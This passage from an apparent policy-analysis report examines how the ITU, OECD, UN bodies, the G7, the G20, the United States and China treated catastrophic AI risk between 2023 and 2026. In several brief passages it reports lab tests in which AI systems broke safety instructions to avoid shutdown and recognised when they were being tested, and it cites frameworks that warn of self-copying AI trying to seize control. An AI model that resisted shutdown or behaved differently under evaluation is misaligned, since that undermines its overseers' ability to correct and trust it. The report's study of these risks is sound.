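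There is little sign that the network's work changed with its mandate, as it should have if the mandate determined the work. The network's joint exercises already focused on testing methods before it was renamed. In the third, in July 2025, institutes checked whether AI agents leaked sensitive data, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. After the renaming, the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out what a model can do, and keeping logs. Members intend to turn next to the capabilities of AI agents, which anyone worried about loss of control would want them to examine.

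An article by the Canadian institute on what evaluators should publish, linked to the Seoul meeting, recommends withholding test data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards to prevent misuse. This mention is enough for a rating of "named" on discussion. The recommendation also shows why testers are hard to judge by their publications, since they can responsibly publish less about more dangerous capabilities.

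The new name may still reduce work on catastrophic risk. Staff will keep testing models, but members set the budgets and decide which tests come first. A finance ministry that funds "measurement" to encourage AI adoption has less reason to pay for an expensive study of whether a model would resist being shut down. No public record yet shows that a government has cut such a study from the network's programme.

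### Cause or record?

| Body | Discussed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Named, narrowly | General |
| UNESCO | General | General |
| Council of Europe | General | General |
| OECD | Named | General |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Named | General |

A sceptic would say that mandates don't explain why forums take up or avoid catastrophic AI risk, because governments write the mandates. Members who want a body to deal with catastrophe will instruct it to, and a missing instruction only means that they did not want it to. Several of the cases support this. Egypt proposed and negotiated the resolution that directs the ITU's development arm to provide technical help and training on AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The G7 asked for a reporting framework and got one. The safety institutes rewrote their remit in a single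 meeting. The Council of Europe's members added a national-security exclusion that their statute did not require.

However, governments' wishes cannot be the whole explanation, because the same governments backed very different texts within nineteen days in May 2024. OECD ministers revised the AI Principles on 3 May, and the Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May. On 22 May, ministers in Seoul named biological weapons and models that evade human oversight as risks. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom backed all three texts, and their views of frontier AI are very unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

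Forums differ partly because their mandates determine which part of a government attends, and so which concerns are raised. Justice and foreign ministries send lawyers to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, economic and digital ministries send officials to the OECD, and telecommunications regulators go to the ITU. A mandate also gives officials a respectable reason to leave a subject to another body. That reason was sound in May 2024, because the summit series was dealing with severe risk. It was weaker after the Paris summit, but no member government appears to have proposed that the OECD or any of the other forums formally take over the task.

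Mandates seem to last longer when they are harder to change. The Council of Europe's exclusion of defence has lasted since 1949 because it is written into a treaty. The ITU's members revise its programme every four years. The safety institutes had only a two-page statement, which did not protect them once several governments came to dislike the word "safety".

None of the five mandates prohibited work on biological misuse or loss of control, and even the broadest did not require it. At the OECD, a few interested officials were enough to get the subject studied, but not adopted. Their scenarios also reached governments by another route. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writers had advised the OECD's staff.

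## Access for experts concerned with AI safety

The OECD's work on catastrophic AI risk began with a workshop to which its staff invited researchers already worried about it. Political scientists have a theory about how experts gain influence through this kind of access. If it explains the differences between forums, the forums that name catastrophic risk should be the ones that give such researchers access.

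### How experts gain influence

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described what he called epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

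- moral beliefs that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound
- shared practices for dealing with the problem, which they expect to make people better off

These experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. In one of Haas's examples, governments had to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer, which is invisible and seven to fifteen miles above the ground. They needed somebody to explain the physical process and the likely consequences of acting or waiting, which they could not learn by guessing at one another's intentions. Experts who explain a problem also influence what a government thinks its interests are, because officials work those out from the explanation. Some of these experts later gain positions in ministries and international secretariats,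 where their views can outlast the alarm that first brought them in. A government they have convinced may then convince others.

Haas wrote that when experts split into factions, governments tend to settle the issue on political grounds. He also noted a rival view in political science, that leaders defer only to advice that serves goals they already had.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most later research on epistemic communities had studied only groups of scientists and single cases. A single case in which experts succeeded can show how they did it, but not how often experts had the same access and changed nothing. Several forums have now given AI safety researchers some form of access, so it is possible to check how often that access led to change.

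### Do AI safety researchers fit the definition?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk fit parts of this description well. They agree that preventing a catastrophe deserves far more effort than it gets. They also largely agree on how one could happen, with companies building increasingly capable systems faster than anyone learns to control them.

Experts concerned with AI safety differ on what counts as evidence. Some rely on laboratory tests in which models deceive their evaluators, others on theoretical arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and there is no accepted method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Their policy proposals also range from better testing to government bans on certain systems to a halt in development.

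Such divisions among experts may not matter much. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control. He concluded that they were several factions with some common ground against shared rivals. Arms controllers could disagree about missile defence and still persuade two governments that they shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war.

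Disagreement in the wider field is a bigger problem for the theory. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from advanced AI at 10% or more. Many AI researchers share the worry, but many others think the danger is small. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Bengio and Hinton now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun has ridiculed the idea.

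A government that wants expert advice on catastrophic AI risk can therefore choose which experts to ask. Governments had less of this choice on the ozone layer as evidence accumulated.

### Inside the British government

Britain before Bletchley fits Haas's account most closely. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of its new taskforce on frontier AI. By September the taskforce's advisory board included Bengio, the American alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

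These advisers worked for the government that chose the summit's subject, guests and draft declaration. After the summit, the taskforce became the permanent AI Safety Institute. Governments had named catastrophic harm, and people who worried about it now had their own office, budget and staff in a ministry. Haas called this last step institutionalisation.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition shortly before Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shortly before New Delhi.

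Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts among them had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the Safety Institute, helped to staff the secretariat. Governments could therefore comment through their nominees, but none could veto a sentence on loss of control.

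The full editions cover AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The 2025 edition reports that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The editions summarise evidence and describe possible safeguards but do not recommend policies.

### The UN's advisory body

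In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI. McNeil (2026) places it at the start of the series of UN initiatives that led to the Scientific Panel. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who has funded and co-founded organisations that study existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for her work on bias in AI training data and a critic of talk about existential risk. With both of them as members, the body was unlikely to make catastrophic risk its top priority.

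Its members could recommend policy, which was outside the remit of the two scientific reports. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, they proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. They did not propose an international agency, but wrote that governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

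Days later the UN General Assembly included the first two proposals in the Global Digital Compact, without tying either to severe risk. Expert access helped create new bodies but did not change how governments described the danger.

### The Scientific Panel

The Assembly later created the Panel through resolution 79/325 and appointed its forty members for three years. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The published list includes 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany, and eight from Africa. Members' fields range from core computer science to ethics and child safety, with AI safety researchers as one group among them, so the Panel as a whole is not an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

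The members elected two co-chairs with different concerns. Bengio worries mainly about how advanced systems behave. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, has worked on disinformation for years. She told Kawamori that the world faced an "information Armageddon".

The Panel had little time. It first met in March 2026 and finished its report within about three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the UN's climate panel spends six to seven years on an assessment, which allows time for extensive review.

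The result was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In the executive summary, the Panel warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave two main reasons:

- Novices may be able to use AI for malicious purposes in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.
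- Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

The Panel was more cautious about biology elsewhere. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the size of that risk. It also treated chemical and biological misuse in the military domain as outside its mandate, because resolution 79/325 excludes military AI.

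Press coverage made the Panel sound more alarmed than it was. Shein reports Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm as a finding of the Panel, but the United Nations press release gives it as his own statement. In the same release, Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high. The forty members agreed to something milder, and only in general terms. No member has to endorse every point, so it is unclear whether all forty accept the sentence on catastrophic outcomes.

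| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at Bletchley | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Chair | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Contributors | More than 100 experts | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers | Appoint members, set the mandate |
| Catastrophic risk | A central subject | One concern among many |
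| Recommends policy | No | No |

The Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula also used by the climate panel. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's evidence. This line is hard to keep to, and the Panel came close to making recommendations when it wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, require action, and that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to ensure that society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". However, it gave no government anything specific to do.

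The two reports reached similar conclusions, but they are less independent than they look. Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other, and the Panel cites the earlier report for several of its main points, including its account of alignment and the warning that evidence may arrive too late to act on. At a private meeting in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues heard from participants who saw views on AI risk converging across forums, partly because both reports raised similar issues.

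### Side events and open letters

Researchers without a seat on an official body have tried to reach governments through events held alongside their meetings. Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe founded AI Safety Connect, a series of events first held around the Paris summit in February 2025 and again during the General Assembly that September. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes the September event, including what researchers and politicians said there.

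Bengio told the audience that three problems could each end in catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, abuse by malicious actors, and AI beyond human control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that some systems "should not be built or deployed". Politicians spoke on the same programme, before the two scientists:

- Finland's foreign minister wanted AI to comply with human rights and humanitarian law.
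- A South Korean official described safety as part of research and development that brings prosperity to all.
- Singapore's digital minister said that developers of AI had to earn the public's trust.
- A senior Indian official called for AI to serve "as a force for democratization".

None of these remarks mentions catastrophic harm, so they rate as general. The politicians chose other subjects even though they had accepted an invitation to an event about the dangers of advanced AI and no negotiating rule stopped them from naming the risk.

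Aguirre was speaking in support of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that Ressa had announced at the General Assembly that week. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and over 70 organisations signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should be off limits. Nine months later in Geneva, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue left red lines out of their list of areas of convergence. Ressa was by then co-chairing the Panel, which shows that outside advocates can gain official roles. But the Panel is barred from making recommendations, so she could not ask for red lines in its report.

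### The brief to the G20

In 2024 the T20, the G20's official network of think tanks, published a policy brief on global catastrophic risk, written by experts for T20 Brasil. The brief was concerned with unprecedented disasters, such as the loss of a quarter of the world's population. It listed advanced AI alongside pandemics, escalating conflicts, ecological collapse and catastrophic climate change, and identified AI as one of the areas with gaps in international governance.

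They asked the G20 to do five things:

1. recognise global catastrophic risk as a priority
2. add it to the agenda of the working group on disaster risk reduction, which the G20 had set up in 2023
3. create a task force to find gaps in governance
4. develop guidelines for prevention and for fair emergency responses
5. use its position to coordinate with the UN, the G7, the OECD and others

The request was modest and suited the G20, because it used an existing working group and leaders could start by including a sentence in their communiqué. The writers still expected resistance, because G20 members disagreed about how important such risks were and the forum deals mainly with economics and finance.

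The leaders did not take up the request in their declaration from Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. They described the humanitarian situation in Gaza as "catastrophic", but wrote about AI in terms of opportunities, digital divides and "safe, secure and trustworthy" development, so the declaration rates as general on AI. Perhaps no leader's office read the brief, which was one of many that the T20 produced that year. The experts could submit advice through an official channel, but nobody had to answer it.

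### Does access lead to coverage?

Experts who worried about catastrophic AI risk had some access in all of the following cases.

| Text | Where the experts were | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Advising the host government | Acted on |
| OECD AI Principles, revised May 2024 | In an expert group alongside the staff | General |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Working for the co-chair's government | Acted on |
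| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | On the Secretary-General's advisory body | General |
| G20 leaders' declaration, 2024 | In the official think-tank network | General |
| Paris statement, 2025 | At side events | General |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | On the summit's programme | General |
| Global Dialogue's areas of convergence, 2026 | Presenting to governments in plenary | General |

Having experts present is not enough to get catastrophic AI risk named in a forum's text, since six of the eight texts did not name it. Their presence makes much more difference to the discussion. In Geneva and New Delhi, and at the OECD, experts were the main reason the discussion was rated "named".

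The adopted text mentioned the risk only when concerned experts worked for a government that was drafting the text. This fits Haas's theory better than a simple count of failures suggests, because he expected experts to have the most influence once they were inside the institutions that make the decisions. An adviser in the host's ministry can put a sentence in the first draft, while a speaker in the plenary hall needs a delegate to propose it.

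However, two texts are a small sample, and Britain was involved in both. The table can't separate the effect of British advisers from that of British ministers.

Governments in Geneva had plenty of expert advice, including the Panel's findings on many subjects. Delegates may have drawn on the parts of the Panel's report that supported what they already wanted, as the rival view in Haas's article would predict. Three of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence (development, capacity gaps and human rights) correspond closely to parts of the report, but none corresponds to its section on agents, which includes a warning about loss of control.

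### Who invites whom

A government may also give these experts access because it is already concerned about AI. A prime minister who fears AI will appoint advisers who share the fear, and in that case the declaration would have mentioned the risk even without them.

The British dates partly support this. The government announced the summit on 7 June 2023 and Hogarth's appointment on 18 June. Hogarth and the advisory board therefore cannot have used their posts to bring about the decision to hold a summit on AI safety, though they could have influenced what it covered. Experts had been warning in public for months before June, so ministers could have accepted their view of the risks without employing them.

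France is a stronger example of governments choosing their experts. Its commission on AI, which began work in September 2023, included LeCun. Its co-chair was Anne Bouverot, who later ran the Paris summit and dismissed existential risk as science fiction. France had expert advice when it dropped catastrophic harm from the summit text. Two rich democracies with strong AI research sectors sought advice on AI in the same year, and each appointed some prominent experts whose views matched the text it later produced.

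The UN is a better place to look for experts' influence, because its members did not set up the Panel out of fear of catastrophe. They gave it a general mandate, appointed forty people from a wide range of fields, and let it elect its own chairs. UN discussion moved from general to "named" between the Dialogue's launch and its first session, where the Panel presented its report, but the adopted text did not change.

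Even here, delegates might have talked more about severe risk in July without the Panel's report. Guterres, who proposed the forty names, was already outspoken about AI, and Bengio had other opportunities to reach diplomats, including briefings to the Security Council. AI capabilities also advanced sharply between the two meetings. The Panel described how Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems had found software flaws that had survived decades of human review. But the Panel did give delegates an official document to cite and an agenda slot to hear about it.

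### Funding and geography

Critics argue that AI safety researchers are too narrow a group to advise the world. Much of the researchers' funding has come from a few rich donors, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2023 *Politico* reported on links between people around Britain's AI taskforce and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major threat. A minister who consults researchers, fellows and think tanks all funded by the same donor may not be getting independent opinions.

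Defenders reply that a source of funding doesn't make a claim false, and that Bengio and Hinton had distinguished careers long before they took up the subject. This is a fair answer on the science but a weaker one on access, because money affects who has time to advise governments even if it changes nobody's mind.

The group is also concentrated in a few countries. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include people at Oxford, Berkeley, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and Concordia AI in Beijing. The 29 national nominees widen the range of views, but commenting on a draft gives them less influence than writing it would.

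The Scientific Panel answers both objections better. Its full members include researchers from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Pakistan, and its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. This broad panel still warned of catastrophic outcomes, so the concern is not confined to one donor's grantees in London and San Francisco. But its report gave the subject less space than Bengio's other report did, which suggests that a narrow membership affects emphasis more than conclusions.

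### Present harms

Another criticism is that talk of future catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is harming now. After the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models replied that the letter ignored actual harms. They pointed to exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

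Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show what happens at a two-day summit, where time spent on rogue AI can't be spent on other topics. Britain kept the Bletchley agenda narrow and left most civil-society groups out, so the critics' claim has some merit there.

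Experts concerned with AI safety have much less access at the UN. The Panel wrote at length about deepfakes, AI-generated sexual abuse of children, chatbots linked to suicides, and translation errors that render "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. It plans further briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and has mentioned financial markets, courts and space as other possible subjects. Loss of control is not among the planned topics, although the Panel could still add it.

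### Whose independence?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel's value depends on its independence, but that its report leaves open what this independence means and how anyone can verify it. Virginia Dignum had served on the Secretary-General's earlier advisory body.

Governments had already disagreed about this when they negotiated the Panel's terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Protecting the Panel from large technology companies was much less contentious.

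The Panel has several safeguards against outside influence. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They had full discretion over the report's content. The United Nations University employs the editors who helped draft it, but the editors answer to the Panel on content.

Tucker and colleagues want to know how these rules and promises work in practice. The secretariat's coordinator is a UN under-secretary-general, and the rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and it called a UN platform a "promising option" for continuous talks between governments and AI developers. Its members may well believe this on the merits, but a sceptical government could read it as the UN's staff making the case for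 the UN, and use that to dismiss the passages on loss of control as well.

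## The preferences of the United States and China

The United States is the most important of the sceptical governments, and it had already voted against the Panel's membership. Costa Rica's co-chair said in Geneva that American and Chinese institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2025. An agreement on frontier AI that left out both countries would therefore cover very little of it. If this gives Washington and Beijing a veto in practice, no forum will go further on catastrophic AI risk than they allow.

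### Blocking, staying away and forum shopping

In a forum that works by consensus, a leading power can block a text by objecting to it. It can also refuse to sign an opt-in declaration. A host who wants the declaration to cover the leading frontier companies therefore has a reason to find out beforehand what Washington and Beijing would sign, and this kind of influence does not appear in a voting record.

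The last option is to take the subject somewhere else. Political scientists use the term forum shopping for when a state chooses, among several bodies that could deal with an issue, the one most likely to give it the result it wants. The standard example is intellectual property. In the 1980s the United States was unhappy with the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries were the majority. It moved the subject into trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market in return for concessions. In 1994 it got an agreement on patents and copyright that could be enforced through trade sanctions. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer showed in 2004 that developing countries then tried the same tactic for the opposite purpose, raising patents in bodies for health, biodiversity and human rights. Weaker states can also shop for forums, but they have less to offer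 other states in return for their support.

This explanation predicts that when the United States or China reverses its position, texts will change soon afterwards in every forum that needs that country's consent, even if the members and rules stay the same. It also predicts, though people mention this less often, that a text will get stronger when a reluctant power stays away, because the remaining governments are free to write what they like.

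### American policy under Biden and Trump

Joe Biden's government did a great deal to bring AI risk into international texts. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists its work on the first General Assembly resolution, a political declaration on military AI, the Council of Europe's treaty, and talks with China. The talks led to an agreement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few commitments from any forum address a catastrophic use of AI so directly, although this one belongs to the military domain, which UN texts on AI leave out.

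Biden's officials, however, did not want binding rules for American companies. They signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but Kraus notes that they had sought exemptions for private companies. The two administrations therefore differ less on binding rules than on what a voluntary text may mention.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025. Kraus gives several reasons for the new line:

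- The administration feared that regulation would slow American companies, and it resented European fines on them.
- It wanted to beat China.
- It distrusted multilateral bodies in general.
- Many Republicans saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing policy on misinformation, diversity and climate change.

Suspicion of "AI safety" probably matters most for how texts are worded. The G7's code of conduct covers misinformation and bias as well as biological weapons, and a government that objects to the first two can easily reject the provisions on biological weapons too.

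At home, the same administration took severe risks fairly seriously. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government testing of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration also complained in the plan that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.

### The G7 from Hiroshima to Kananaskis

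The G7 is the best forum for studying the effect of American preferences, because its seven members and its practice of deciding by consensus stayed the same while the US administration changed.

Japan chaired the group in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October, two days before Bletchley, G7 leaders welcomed the resulting code of conduct, which sets out eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after a system's release, and the code includes a list of what developers should look for:

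- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways AI could "lower barriers to entry" for people who want such weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, breaches of privacy, disinformation and threats to democratic values
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community

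The code rates as "acted on" because the governments explicitly attached a procedure to mass-casualty weapons and self-copying models. A strict rater might object that companies carry out the procedure and may ignore it, but the rating depends on what governments aimed a procedure at.

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said that the G7 code was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023. He had an interest in claiming the credit, but the commitments do contain nearly the same phrases about barriers to weapons development and about models that "self-replicate". So American language entered a G7 text within about three months, under a Japanese chair who was already interested in the subject.

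At the Apulia summit in June 2024, chaired by Italy, leaders promised to harness the benefits and manage the risks of AI, and they supported the OECD's work on a reporting framework for the code. The communiqué's passages on AI mention neither weapons nor loss of control, so it rates as general. A lenient coder could give the communiqué the code's higher rating, because the leaders were helping to put the code into practice. In the best-known contribution to the discussion, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was worried about machines that decide to kill, which is grave but does not imply mass casualties, so the discussion also rates as general.

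Three weeks before the Apulia summit, all seven G7 governments had backed the Seoul ministerial statement, which addressed biological weapons and models that evade oversight. The leaders' wording at Apulia was softer, even though Biden was still president and American policy had not changed in between.

Canada hosted the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, Trump's first G7 summit after his return. Leaders adopted a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". Their main concerns were the load on power grids and "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the two flagship projects, a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help small firms adopt it. It found that the discussions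 mostly left out the governance of leading models. The statement rates as general rather than silent only because leaders mentioned some risks, including the risk of having too little AI.

| Text | Chair | US president | Strongest words on danger | Discussed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Japan | Biden | Weapons of mass destruction, self-copying models | Acted on | Acted on |
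| Apulia communiqué, 2024 | Italy | Biden | "Risks" of AI | General | General |
| Kananaskis statement, 2025 | Canada | Trump | "Disruption and exclusion" | General | General |

### Canada's choice or Trump's?

The G7 presidency rotates every January, so the chair changed at the same time as the American government. Canada, the new chair, had its own reasons to write about prosperity. It had a new prime minister, Mark Carney, and its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said a week before the summit that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

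Still, Canada had not lost interest in safety. Shamir and Khullar report that Canada and Britain agreed at the same summit to a partnership between their AI safety institutes, which needed nobody else's consent. Canada had replaced the usual long communiqué with short statements on single subjects, largely to avoid a quarrel with Trump, who had withdrawn his endorsement of the communiqué after leaving the last summit Canada hosted, in 2018. Before a G20 meeting in September 2026, Canada signalled that it would push to balance innovation with public trust and safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

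France and India had accepted strong language at meetings hosted by others but left it out of the texts they wrote as hosts, which suggests that those texts reflected their own preferences. Canada's conduct looks similar but probably has a different cause. As G7 chair, it needed a text that all seven governments would adopt, including the United States, whose vice-president had recently complained in Paris about "hand-wringing" over safety. Canada may instead have changed its emphasis again over fifteen months.

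A Trump presidency is compatible with a G7 text that mentions AI safety. At the 2018 Charlevoix summit, Canada was in the chair and Trump was president, just as in 2025, and the leaders promised in their statement on AI to encourage industry to address safety, bias and "potential misuse". Trump's first government also belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, which G7 countries and others founded in 2020 to support responsible AI. But by 2025 the word "safety" had become politically charged in Washington in a way it had not been in 2018.

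Kraus argues that Trump cannot explain the whole retreat, since other members had been moving the same way. His example is that France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act in November 2023. This supports his argument only weakly, because all three governments also signed the Bletchley declaration that month. They were evidently able to resist regulation and still name the danger in a voluntary text.

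France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted its leaders at Évian in June. That summit makes it hard to separate the chair's influence from that of the United States, because any mild wording could be due to either France, which had dropped severe harm from the Paris statement, or Trump, who was still in office.

The United States thus seems to have influenced the G7, but less than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. The leaders' text had already dropped severe risk by 2024, and in 2025 it lost ordinary language about safety as well.

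### The G20 without Washington, and under it

The G20 offers a test of the second prediction. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration over its objections. The absence of the most reluctant government made no visible difference to how the G20 treated catastrophic AI risk. The members wrote about development, access for Africa and trustworthy AI, much as they had in Rio de Janeiro a year earlier, and the text rates as general.

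A year later the United States held the presidency. Stan cites a Reuters report that a White House official asked members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, just before a two-day meeting of ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September. Stan calls the argument procedural because the United States proposed no rules of its own and only asked members not to create an institution that could write some.

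Ministers at the G20 innovation meeting agreed on a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They adopted principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), and warned against excessively strict rules for technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. Neither the IANS nor the RYT9 account mentions a severe danger from AI itself, which suggests that the ministers' treatment of AI risk was "general" at most. In the same week, another part of the G20, its finance ministers, heard from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat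 to financial stability.

Leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. They will probably start from the ministers' principles and issue a declaration that praises innovation and creates no new body. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and plans to focus on AI standards. Standards are a good choice if Britain wants American support, because existing technical bodies can write them and companies can adopt them voluntarily. The plan does not yet amount to taking up catastrophic risk, because standards can cover tests for dangerous capabilities but also unrelated matters such as file formats.

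### China's position

China's government has talked about control of AI for longer and more consistently than the US government has. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that AI should always remain under human control and called for cooperation to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing it. It signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks later. In 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published a safety framework that lists, among future risks, AI systems that copy themselves, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. A UN text that included this risk in the same words would clearly be rated "named".

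"Human control" can mean several things, though. In the 2023 initiative, the phrase appears alongside demands that developers make their systems explainable and traceable. Chinese officials also use "controllable" for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Reading every use as a warning about losing control of AI would therefore overstate Beijing's alarm, but the 2024 framework suggests that the phrase is more than a slogan.

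The other half of China's position, set out in the same initiative, is that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. China also objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers. In July 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, four months after the American-led resolution on safe AI. Both passed without a vote. Each power used the General Assembly to put its preferred subject on record, and neither asked for any mention of catastrophic risk.

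China then began to build a forum of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and a year later 29 countries, fewer than a sixth of the UN's members, signed up to it. In the action plan that accompanied Li's proposal, China called for risk assessments, testing systems, shared information on threats and emergency responses, along with infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. People worried about frontier AI ask for similar tools, but the plan ties them to AI risks in general, so it counts as general, for the same reason as paragraph 6 of resolution 78/265.

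The United States has also sought out forums that suit it. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that want secure supply chains for AI. On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration, which VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The signatories want to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, power supplies and networks. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains and security. The declaration rates as general because it deals more with threats to the AI industry than with dangers the industry creates.

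A Chinese spokeswoman replied that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. China has taken this position since 2023, and it also suits China's interests because those groupings leave it out.

### China's year in charge of APEC

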